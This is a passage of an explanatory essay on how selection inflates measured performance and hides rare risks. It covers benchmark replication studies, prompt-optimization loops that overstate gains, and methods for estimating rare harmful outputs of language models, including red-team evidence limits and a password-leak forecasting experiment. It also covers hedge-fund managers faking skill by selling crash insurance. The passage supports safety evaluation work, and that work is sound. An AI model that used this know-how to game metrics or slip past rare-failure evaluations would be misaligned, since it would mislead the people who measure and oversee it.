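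Let L(S) be a model's error rate on the old test set and L(S′) its error rate on the new one. L(D) and L(D′) are the error rates it would have on unlimited data from the sources of those two sets. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, the part of the drop caused by tuning or selecting models on the old test set. The second is the *distribution gap*, the part caused by the new data differing in kind from the old. The third, which Recht and colleagues call the *generalization gap*, is only sampling error, because nobody had used the new set to choose a model. With 10,000 pictures, it is unlikely to exceed 1 percentage point.

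The researchers collected new pictures from the same sources as the originals and followed the original procedures closely. Two of them did the labelling that students had done for the original CIFAR-10, and paid online workers checked the ImageNet pictures. Every model was less accurate on the new sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

We can't tell how much of a single model's drop is due to adaptivity, because L(D) is unknown. Recht and colleagues therefore compared models from a decade of research. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test images. If tuning had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test would have come with less than a point on the new one. Instead, it came with about 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet, and the ranking of the models barely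 changed. On CIFAR-10, an older method fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent, while the best model fell only from 98.4 to 95.5.

Harder pictures would produce this pattern. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which each classifier has a skill s and the difficulty of the pictures is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A classifier's accuracy is then Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A higher μ lowers every classifier's accuracy but keeps their ranking the same, and the most accurate classifiers drop the least.

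Small choices about which pictures to include changed the test's difficulty a great deal. Recht and colleagues recorded how often workers picked each picture as an example of its category, and used this to build three versions of the ImageNet test from the same candidates, removing wrongly labelled pictures from all three. In the version closest to the original, workers had picked the average picture 73 percent of the time, and the models scored 11.8 points lower than on the old test. In the version with the most frequently picked pictures, the average was 93 percent, and the models scored 2.1 points higher than on the old test.

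The slope is less decisive than it looks because it combines the effects of harder pictures and tuning. If harder pictures made the best models' accuracy drop five points less than the worst models', and tuning made it drop two points more, the slope would still be above 1. Recht and colleagues also accept that tuning may have accounted for about the same drop in every model, which would not affect the slope. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points altogether, so unless the new pictures were easier, tuning accounted for no more than that, give or take a point for sampling error.

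### A correction, and the same test with text

Part of the ImageNet drop came from a selection effect in how the new test set was made. Recht and colleagues matched new pictures to old ones by how often workers picked them, but with only about ten workers per picture, these rates were noisy. The pool of new candidates also contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered theirs. A new picture with a high rate was therefore more likely than an old one to owe it to luck. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compares this to flipping coins. If you flip many fair coins ten times each and keep only those that land heads every time, their results match those of coins that always land heads, but about half of their later flips will be tails.

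Engstrom and colleagues did the equivalent by showing each picture to 40 new workers. The workers picked the old pictures 85.2 percent of the time and the new ones 80.7 percent, although the first measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead. After the researchers corrected for this difference, only 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, with a margin of 1.5. They could not determine how much of this remainder came from adaptivity and how much from other causes.

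The correction also weakens the argument from the slope, because the ImageNet slope becomes 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, and so could be as low as 0.92. The best model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 26 points higher than AlexNet, a network from 2012. With a slope of 0.92, the better model would lose about two points more than AlexNet. The corrected data are therefore still evidence against a large adaptivity gap that grew over the years, but they don't rule out a small one.

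In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise with SQuAD, a benchmark in which a model answers questions by marking words in a Wikipedia passage. They ran more than 100 models from the public leaderboard on four new test sets. The usual score, F1, measures how far the marked words overlap with a correct answer, from 0 to 100. On new Wikipedia passages, F1 differed from the original by 1.5 points on average, and 95 percent of the models were within 2.7 points. The slope was 0.92. Adaptivity predicts a slope below 1, but such small differences left little for it to explain.

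The models lost much more on other kinds of text: 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. The researchers collected questions the same way each time, so the change of text must have caused these losses. Some of the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set and lost at most 3 points. The questions were therefore not much harder for people, which makes the models' losses a clear case of brittleness.

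### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Rebuilt test sets provide only indirect evidence about tuning. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured its effect directly. In each run, they trained 30 versions of a network with randomly chosen settings, such as the learning rate. They then picked one version by its accuracy on a validation set, which is the accepted method, and one by its accuracy on the test set. The difference between the two test scores is the gain from tuning on the test set. They repeated this 30 times for each of eight networks on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in total.

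Cheating helped slightly on every benchmark. The average benefit was between 0.08 and 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the network, and between about 0.7 and 1.6 points on MNIST-1D, a small artificial benchmark, and MRPC, a small benchmark for recognizing paraphrases. There was no benefit in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, almost always because both methods picked the same version. On every benchmark, the same network came out best with or without cheating. When Fregonara and colleagues tested their chosen CIFAR-10 networks on the pictures collected by Recht and colleagues, any advantage of the networks picked by cheating was within the usual variation between runs.

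One reason for the small effect is that networks trained on the same benchmark make many of the same mistakes. If two equally good models disagree on a share q of n test questions, with only one of them right on each, luck typically makes their scores differ by √(q/n). That is 0.2 points for 10,000 pictures with 5 percent disagreement, and 11 points for 16 questions with 20 percent disagreement. An optimizer therefore cannot gain much from luck on the larger test, even if it compares many models, but it can gain a lot on the smaller test by comparing only a few.

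Fregonara and colleagues tested a mild form of tuning. They chose settings at random, whereas a researcher usually studies the last result before choosing the next experiment. They also measured one search at a time, but results on a popular benchmark reflect the combined choices of hundreds of groups. A run with 100 versions on MNIST-1D gave similar results, but nobody has measured the direct effect of much longer or cleverer searches in this way.

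### Where selection did inflate the score

Robots often learn in simulators, and here the sample can be small because it consists of the simulators themselves. Engineers vary the mass, friction and other settings at random because they do not know the true values. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define the *simulation optimization bias* as

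E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

Here θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the robot's policy, the rule by which it acts. Ĵₙ(θ) is the policy's average score in n randomly drawn simulators, and J(θ) is its expected score over all possible simulators. The bias is an example of the optimizer's curse. It is never negative, because in each sample of simulators the selected policy scores at least as well as the truly best policy. As n grows, the expected bias shrinks or stays the same.

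Muratore and colleagues calculated the bias for an invented problem in which someone on either Mars or Venus is about to be shot into the air by a catapult and sets its spring to keep the flight as low as possible. With a sample of 30 random draws of the planet, the bias was 0.9 metres, meaning that the simulated flight was on average that much lower than any setting could really achieve.

They also trained policies for two real devices, one that tilts a plate to keep a ball centered and one that balances a pole on a moving cart. Policies trained in a single simulator, set to the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real devices, they failed every pole trial and all but two of the ball trials. Policies trained in many randomized simulators usually worked.

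This success does not show how much of the failure came from selection and how much from brittleness, because varied training reduces both. A real device differs from any simulator, so the failures must partly reflect a distribution gap. Muratore and colleagues could not compute the bias for the two devices. They instead estimated an upper limit on a related quantity, how far a policy fell short of the best possible one, and used it to decide when to stop training.

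The evidence is cleaner for language models that rewrite their own instructions, because Hu and Tang could compare every reported gain with accuracy on 600 questions that came from the same source but were not used for selection. The models proposed four new versions at a time, and after the first round most proposals were worse than the current instruction. Only 4 to 39 percent improved on it across four groups of runs, and using stronger models changed this little.

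When a loop had only 16 questions for scoring, its scores could rise without any real improvement. Four runs on each of two tasks started from a competent instruction. When the task was to classify general questions by the kind of answer they need, the reported gain averaged 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell by 2.2 points. When the task was to classify bank customers' queries, the reported gain averaged 14.1 points, while true accuracy did not change.

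Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a published program that improves instructions by having a model reflect on its failures. With 16 questions for validation, GEPA's internal score rose by 38.8 points on the general questions, when the real gain was 19.2. On the bank queries it rose by 18.8 points, for a real gain of about 1. When they restarted GEPA from its own best result, the score rose by another 25 points on each task, while accuracy rose by 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 questions, the second round showed gains of only 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real ones were 0.8 and 1.9. (GEPA's developers had reported their own results on separate test data, so these findings do not contradict them.)

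A change of distribution can't explain these differences, so they are the clearest measured case of an adaptivity gap. But selection inflated the instructions' scores more than it lowered their accuracy. Hu and Tang showed that if every proposal is slightly bad and the noise is large enough, a loop with fresh questions each time will get steadily worse while each accepted change seems to improve it. They looked for such a decline in a pre-registered experiment that reused its 16 questions. The loops ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, which is within the margin of error, although the scores they used for selection had risen by 12.5 points. One possible reason for the lack of a clear decline is that an instruction with a lucky score is hard to replace, since the next one must beat it on the same questions.

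Stricter rules for accepting changes did not improve complete runs, but a small audit made the reported gains more accurate. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error of a reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

### Average accuracy and the tail

All these experiments measure averages, and a rare disaster hardly changes an average, as Christiano pointed out. If a classifier makes a disastrous mistake on one picture in 100,000, a new test set of 10,000 will probably contain no such picture. Even if it contains one, accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, while sampling error can be 1 point. Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, so confusing two breeds of dog counts as much as overlooking a pedestrian.

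Another problem with citing these null results against a drift towards hidden risk is that a system exposed to such risk keeps its premium in any retest without a disaster, as in the model of 1,000 strategies. Its results will therefore lie on the same line as other systems' results, with a slope near 1.

The decomposition by Recht and colleagues shows why. In the earlier example, the fund's crash risk earns it an extra 0.5 percent in a calm month but costs it 0.3 percent a month on average. If neither the old sample nor the new one contains a crash, both show a gain of 0.5, or an average loss of −0.5. The adaptivity gap is then −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8, and the distribution gap is zero because the market has not changed. The generalization gap is 0.3 − (−0.5) = +0.8. It cancels the adaptivity gap, so the fund shows no drop between the two samples. Recht and colleagues could treat the generalization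 gap as small because a classifier's error on each picture is either 0 or 1. For a rare and very large loss, the gap can be as large as the effect the investigator wants to measure.

An inflated average isn't good evidence of a hidden disaster either, because the optimizer's curse alone can produce it. Hu and Tang's 600 held-out questions were enough to reveal lucky answers to ordinary questions, but probably too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in 100,000.

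## Measuring failures too rare to appear in testing

To compare the exposure of two systems, investigators must estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. The simplest way is to run more tests, but this soon becomes impractical. Investigators can also search for failures, sample dangerous situations more often and correct the estimate for the oversampling, or extrapolate from near-failures. Each method can miss a kind of failure that nobody has looked for, and extrapolation is the most likely to do so.

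### How many tests a rare failure takes

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a system fails each independent test with a small probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests drops to 5 percent when pn is about 3. It therefore takes about 3/p tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. That is 299 tests for a failure rate of 1 percent, and about 3 million for a rate of one in a million.

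Comparing the failure rates of two systems takes far more tests. If selection has doubled a failure rate from one in a million to two in a million, an investigator needs about 23 million tests of each system to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Those tests would produce, on average, about 23 failures in the baseline and 46 in the selected system.

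A clean test record is weak evidence when failures are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 harmful requests and two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, it lowers those odds by only about a quarter.

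In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) reported this problem with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand without falling. The median version of the agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, which is more than training had taken. The researchers also compared 50 versions from different stages of training, but 36 of them never fell during random testing, so the tests could not rank those 36.

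### Searching with a learned predictor

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from the starting conditions, how likely the agent was to fail. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used failures recorded earlier in training, when the agent was weaker. To find a fall, they drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new poses until it fell. The median search took 33 episodes, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For an agent driving a simulated car, the median search found a crash in 5 episodes, 198 times fewer than random testing.

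The method assumes that earlier, weaker versions of a system fail in ways related to how the final version fails. That is reasonable for a humanoid that gradually learns to balance, but less so for a risk that training favoured. If later training introduced a new weakness because the weakness raised the score, the earlier versions would provide no examples of it.

The researchers also repeated the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. One humanoid agent did not fail from any of them, although it still fell from other poses. It had apparently learned to handle the cases it met in training but still had the general weakness. An investigator looking for selected risk should therefore test situations that were not used in the optimization.

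### Importance sampling

A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. Importance sampling estimates the frequency by testing dangerous situations more often than they naturally occur and giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate. The estimate from n tests is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if test i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is the natural probability of the situation divided by its probability in the test.

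Suppose a car meets black ice on one trip in 10,000, crashes on a fifth of those trips, and never crashes otherwise. Its failure rate is 0.00002 per trip, so plain sampling would need about 150,000 trips for a good chance of seeing one crash. An investigator instead runs 1,000 simulated trips, half of them on ice, and sees about 100 crashes. Each crash is weighted by the real frequency of ice divided by its simulated frequency, which is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by the 1,000 trips gives 0.00002, the correct rate.

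This works only if the test covers every important way of failing. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a low sun blinds its camera, which happens on one trip in 10,000, but the investigator's simulator produces this only once in a million trips. The true failure rate is then 0.00012. In 999 out of 1,000 such studies, no blinded car appears, so the estimate stays near 0.00002. In the remaining one, a single crash with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 0.1. The method is correct on average, but almost every study underestimates the risk by a factor of six.

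Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to choose which situations to oversample. To estimate the failure rate within a factor of three 95 percent of the time, they needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 for the humanoid (a 34-fold reduction) and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car (14-fold). These reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate has to cover all the common ways of failing.

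Language models need a different version of the method, because the same question can produce a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) made harmful answers more common by shifting a model's internal activations. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

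They also found that ordinary testing can rank models wrongly. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer of 313 harmful requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of even rarer events by changing the model's weights. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they had established independently, some as low as one in a billion. In their most easily checked setting, for events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation needed to train the altered model. The models were small, with at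 most 2.6 billion parameters, and many of the events were simple, chosen because their true probabilities could be worked out.

Importance sampling can return an estimate of exactly zero when the search for dangerous inputs fails. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, often saw this for the rarest outputs of very small language models. If the estimates for a selected system and its baseline were both zero, the two would look equally safe even if one were much riskier.

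Parulekar and Liu used another method, multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. An investigator keeps the tenth of the samples that came closest to failure, makes varied copies of them, and repeats the process. If it takes six rounds to reach failure, the probability of failure is about (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to half-written answers by sampling more continuations of those that seem likely to end badly. Both methods need some measure of how close a sample is to failure.

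The Alignment Research Center hoped to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes it. For example, if a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability could be calculated as 10⁻⁴⁰. But by September 2024 the center's methods had not outperformed importance sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also found that importance sampling had lower average errors than methods that extrapolated from a model's internal activity.

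### Extrapolating from near-failures

Extrapolation needs no failures either, only a measure of how close each test came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. They converted it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line in the tail:

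log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues forecast the score Q that one query in n exceeds by setting log(1/n) = aQ + b, which gives Q = −(log n + b)/a. They fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in an evaluation.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. Extending it gives a p of about 0.2 percent for one query in 10,000 and 1.7 percent for one in 100,000. So an evaluation of 1,000 queries, none of which is likely to produce the behaviour, yields a forecast for a much larger deployment.

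The researchers tested this on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72 percent of the time. These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, and the line was fitted to only ten scores.

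### Where the forecasts go wrong

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out what the error of such a forecast consists of. For the highest score in a deployment,

forecast − actual ≈ T + C − G

T is noise from which inputs happen to end up in the evaluation and the deployment. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor that depends on how fast scores rise in the tail. A line fitted to ten scores tends to be too steep, which makes T positive on average. Noise alone therefore makes forecasts slightly too pessimistic.

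The other two terms depend on the model. C comes from curvature. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line further into the tail, and too low if they rise faster. G appears when deployment includes a rare, riskier kind of input that the evaluation lacks. G is never negative, so it can only push the forecast towards underestimating the risk. There is also a remainder, which is small for some kinds of tail but as large as the noise for others.

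Schwarzer and Niekum tested this on 85,601 prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that a moderation system had marked as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeatedly made forecasts from 44 randomly chosen prompts. The forecast was too low for all eleven. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The error showed no consistent trend with model size.

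With 5,000 evaluation prompts and other scores, such as reply length, the forecasts were instead too high on average for four out of five scores. One likely reason is that some scores have a maximum, and the forecast line continues past it.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small evaluation and a large deployment, measured the forecast error and trained the model to reduce it. In one test, a language model had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32 percent of the prompts were strong attacks, so an evaluation of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training on forecast error cut the squared error on new passwords about 60-fold, which made the typical error about eight times smaller. Training only to lower the risk cut the squared error less than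 6-fold. In the other main test, an agent had to cross a grid that occasionally contained traps. The squared error fell 14-fold, but ordinary training for higher reward did just as well.

On the toxic prompts the gain was much smaller. Squared error fell by a factor of 3.2, and the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out groups of prompts. An earlier attempt on the same kind of prompts had ruined the models, and their replies were mostly asterisks.

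Training can make a model's failures easier to forecast and also more likely. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against raising the risk, and with a fixed split of the inputs, the squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. Their main method, which includes the safeguard, lowered that probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. This reduction is welcome in a product, but it would spoil a comparison between a selected system and its baseline, because training would remove the risk that the investigator wants to measure.

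### A kind of input that the evaluation lacks

Suppose that in the earlier example, one query in 10,000 belongs to a different kind and produces the unwanted behaviour half the time. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these, in which case the fitted line is the same as before. The highest probability it forecasts among 100,000 queries is still 1.7 percent, though about ten of them have a probability of 50 percent. Fitting a better curve would not help, because two models can behave identically on all the common queries and differ completely on the rare ones, and any forecast based only on the common queries would be the same for both. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same point, and their own training succeeded partly because the training sets contained the rare kind of input.

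Hidden risk that selection favours is probably this kind of case. In the model of 1,000 strategies, the exposed strategies that win selection have no crash in their records. Their results have the same spread as everyone else's but are shifted upwards by the premium of 0.1. An investigator who extrapolated from each strategy's worst periods would therefore judge these strategies slightly safer than the ordinary ones.

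Real exposure to rare losses may leave more traces in ordinary results. A fund that sells puts loses some money when the market falls modestly, so its bad days give some information about how it would fare in a crash. But LJM's stated worst-case loss of 20 percent was a crude extrapolation from such days, and it was far too low. The firm's stress tests came much closer, but only because everyone knew what kind of event to test.

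Selection can also distort the near-failures. An optimizer that penalizes them will favour candidates that had few in its sample, partly by luck. If the investigator fits the line to that same sample, the forecast will probably underestimate the selected system's failure rate, and by more than it does for a baseline that wasn't selected on that sample. The error would then hide the difference the investigator is looking for.

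### Comparing two systems fairly

A measured failure rate depends on how testers search for failures as well as on the system. If a request has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, sending it 100 times has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare such rates when they shouldn't. A comparison is sound only if both rates are valid measurements of comparable quantities.

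An investigator should test the selected system and its matched baseline equally hard, using the same number of attempts, the same computing budget and the same definition of failure. Otherwise a suspicious investigator who searches the selected system harder will find more failures in it even if the two are equally risky. The investigator also has to build any predictor or altered model separately for each system, since a tool designed for one may work badly on the other.

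Equal search effort still helps little if the search cannot distinguish risky systems from safe ones. Kaur considers an attack that succeeds against 90 percent of risky systems and 10 percent of safe ones. One failure of this attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers would be if risky systems gave bad answers 0.1 percent of the time and safe ones 0.05 percent. An attack that succeeds against 90 percent of both provides no evidence.

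The investigator should keep the natural frequency of failure separate from the worst case found. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 with the wording most likely to produce one. The second number matters if users will try many wordings, but it is not the rate for a typical user. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimized search can also find failures too rare ever to occur in practice.

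Real user traffic may be the best guide to how often failures occur in normal use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes using a sample of this traffic to forecast rates of misbehaviour in three OpenAI models, before release for GPT-5.4 and in retrospect for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across 60 pairs of a model release and a type of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. However, where rates had barely changed since the previous model, the forecasts were better than assuming no change in only three of nine categories. Replaying traffic is also plain sampling, so it still takes about 3/p conversations to see a failure of probability p.

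Severity has to be reported with probability because exposure is the product of the two. Suppose one system fails once in 10,000 uses at a cost of $1,000, and another fails once in a million uses at a cost of $1 million. The second fails 100 times less often, but its exposure is $1 per use, compared with 10 cents for the first. Importance sampling can estimate exposure directly if the investigator replaces cᵢ in the formula with the loss in test i. Missing a kind of failure then makes the estimate even less accurate, since the rarest failures may also be the most expensive.

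## Fund managers and trained hedging agents

Selection favors exposure to catastrophic risk only if the exposure earns a premium, and in most fields it is hard to tell whether it does. In finance the premium has a market price. A manager without skill can build a good record by selling insurance against crashes, and several studies of hedge funds find that exposed funds earned more. Trained networks provide better evidence about causes, because a researcher can change what the training rewards and keep everything else the same.

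### How to imitate a skilled manager

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, describe an invented manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year Treasury bills by at least 10 percentage points. The bills yield 4 percent, and Oz has no investment skill. At the start of each year, Oz sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10 percent probability occurs, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each contract sells for its expected cost, $100,000. Oz puts the investors' money and the proceeds into Treasury bills and sells only as many contracts as the fund could pay out in full. In millions of dollars, the number of contracts c must satisfy

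c = 100 + 0.1c

which gives about 111.

In nine years out of ten, the event does not happen and the $111 million in bills grows to $115.5 million, a return of 15.5 percent. When the event does happen, the buyers collect $111 million and the investors keep about $4.5 million. The average return is about 4.4 percent, barely more than the bills alone would earn. Yet Oz has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without a crash. Oz also charges the usual hedge-fund fees of 2 percent of assets a year plus 20 percent of any return above the benchmark. Over five years, these fees average more than $19 million, even counting the cases where the fund collapses.

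Foster and Young prove that a manager can imitate any series of excess returns in this way. Suppose a skilled manager multiplies the benchmark's return by x, for example 1.03, each year. The imitator sells contracts that pay out with probability 1 − 1/x. With probability 1/x, the contracts pay nothing and the fund grows by the same factor as the skilled manager's. Otherwise the fund loses everything, so its chance of lasting T years is 1/xᵀ. Someone who imitates an extra 3 percent a year has a 74 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 55 percent chance of lasting twenty. For an extra 10 percent a year, the chances are 39 and 15 percent. Daily reports would not expose the imitator any sooner than yearly ones.

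The two records are identical until the crash, so no statistic computed from returns can tell them apart. Suppose one manager in ten can really beat the bills, as Oz appears to, and the other nine imitate this. Imitators then hold about 84 percent of the clean records after five years and about half after 20 years.

Foster and Young find that the usual proposals to change how managers are paid would do little to remedy this. Suppose a manager receives nothing for ten years and then 20 percent of the fund's total gain over the benchmark. If the benchmark doubles in that time, a manager who imitates an extra 3 percent a year has a 74 percent chance of collecting about 14 percent of the original fund. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund also helps little, because the imitator's stake earns the benchmark return on average.

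Fines have a different problem. Suppose the manager must deposit an amount δ for each dollar in the fund and loses it if the fund collapses. Let φ be the total fee and X the total factor by which a skilled manager beats the benchmark. The skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and gained δ(X − 1), so the job is worth taking only if

φ > δ(X − 1)

The imitator collects the fee with probability 1/X and loses the deposit otherwise, so the scheme pays if

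φ/X > δ(1 − 1/X)

Multiplying both sides by X gives the first condition again. So a fine that keeps out every imitator who cares only about average gains also keeps out the skilled managers.

Foster and Young conclude in a later version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will not end the gaming unless investors can also see the managers' positions. Makarov and Plantin are more hopeful in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (2015). In a simplified version of their model, managers may secretly choose any pattern of gains and losses, and a manager who wants to look skilled does best by selling disaster insurance and adding some noise to disguise it. Makarov and Plantin propose a contract that moves the payment dates according to the manager's cumulative performance, which works because gambling can mislead investors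 only for a time. They aim to stop managers from gambling, which may be easier than keeping unskilled managers out, as Foster and Young want to do.

### Scores that resist the trick

Investors could also change how they score managers. Many use the Sharpe ratio, which compares return with volatility. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how to maximize the expected ratio with options. The best strategy cuts off the largest gains and has a fat tail of losses. An unusually large gain raises volatility, so a manager can improve the ratio by selling the chance of one. A larger sample would not fix this, because such a strategy would still have a high ratio if investors knew the exact probability of every outcome.

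The same group looked for a better measure in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002). In the version published in 2007, they give conditions under which there is a measure that managers cannot game. It resembles the average, over the fund's returns, of a power utility function, which gives heavy losses much more weight than gains of the same size.

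A simple example is −1/W, where W is the fund's value at the end of a year divided by what Treasury bills would have produced. A manager who just holds the bills scores −1 every year. Oz scores −0.9 in a good year and about −23 in a crash, which averages about −3.1, so selling the contracts lowers Oz's expected score. But a five-year record still has a 59 percent chance of containing no crash, in which case Oz scores −0.9 every year and beats the honest manager. The measure removes the manager's incentive to add exposure, but investors who choose the best of many records would still choose lucky imitators.

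### What hedge-fund returns show

Foster and Young show what managers could do, but not how many do it. Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, looked for signs of exposure to tail risk in 6,252 funds between 1994 and 2009. They included funds that had since closed, and left out each fund's first 18 months because funds often join a database only after a good start. They measured the stock market's tail risk each month from the worst daily falls of individual shares, and estimated how each fund's returns moved with it. The fifth of funds that lost most when tail risk rose earned over 6 percent a year more than the fifth that held up best, after adjustment for standard risk factors.

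The sample includes the crises of 1998 and 2007–2008, so the exposed funds came out ahead even after those losses. In the model of 1,000 strategies, by contrast, exposure loses money in the long run. Buyers of crash insurance may really overpay, or the 16 years may have contained fewer or milder crises than one should expect, and a record of that length is too short to show which.

Jiang and Kelly also found that for each extra percentage point a fund lost in the 1998 crisis, it lost a further 0.56 points on average in the 2007–2008 crisis. Bad luck in 1998 should not predict losses nine years later, so the funds probably had a lasting exposure. That exposure may not have been hidden, since a fund that always holds a lot of shares will also do badly in both crises. The comparison also leaves out any fund that the first crisis destroyed.

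Exposure was greater in young funds and in funds whose managers had none of their own money at risk. This fits selection by investors, because a young fund needs a good record to attract money. Measuring that selection would require figures on how much money investors moved into the exposed funds, which the gap in returns does not provide.

Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, confirmed the return gap with a different measure and looked for its source in the funds' holdings. Their measure is the probability that a fund has its worst months when the stock market does, adjusted for the size of the losses. Among funds that invest mainly in shares, those with the most tail risk earned 4.68 percent a year more than those with the least. Funds whose returns resembled a put seller's had more tail risk, and so did firms that held shares prone to fall in crashes. Firms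 that had bought puts on more companies generally had less. The holdings data come from filings that list only what a firm owns, so they do not show the puts it has sold.

Some of these results suggest that managers chose the exposure for the sake of the score. Tail risk was higher in funds whose fee contracts rewarded good returns more strongly, and after poor performance. Makarov and Plantin's model likewise predicts that managers whose early promise has faded are especially likely to gamble. But managers did not choose all of the exposure. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, tail risk rose more in funds that had relied on it for financing than in other funds. Some managers also apparently saw the danger coming and reduced their exposure. Funds had bought more puts before the crisis, and in October 2008 they had less tail risk than their pre-crisis shareholdings implied.

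Agarwal and colleagues found more tail risk in funds that borrow, whereas Jiang and Kelly found more in funds that do not. The two studies used different measures and samples, so the evidence for the return gap is stronger than the evidence about which funds take the risk.

### Skill at selling insurance

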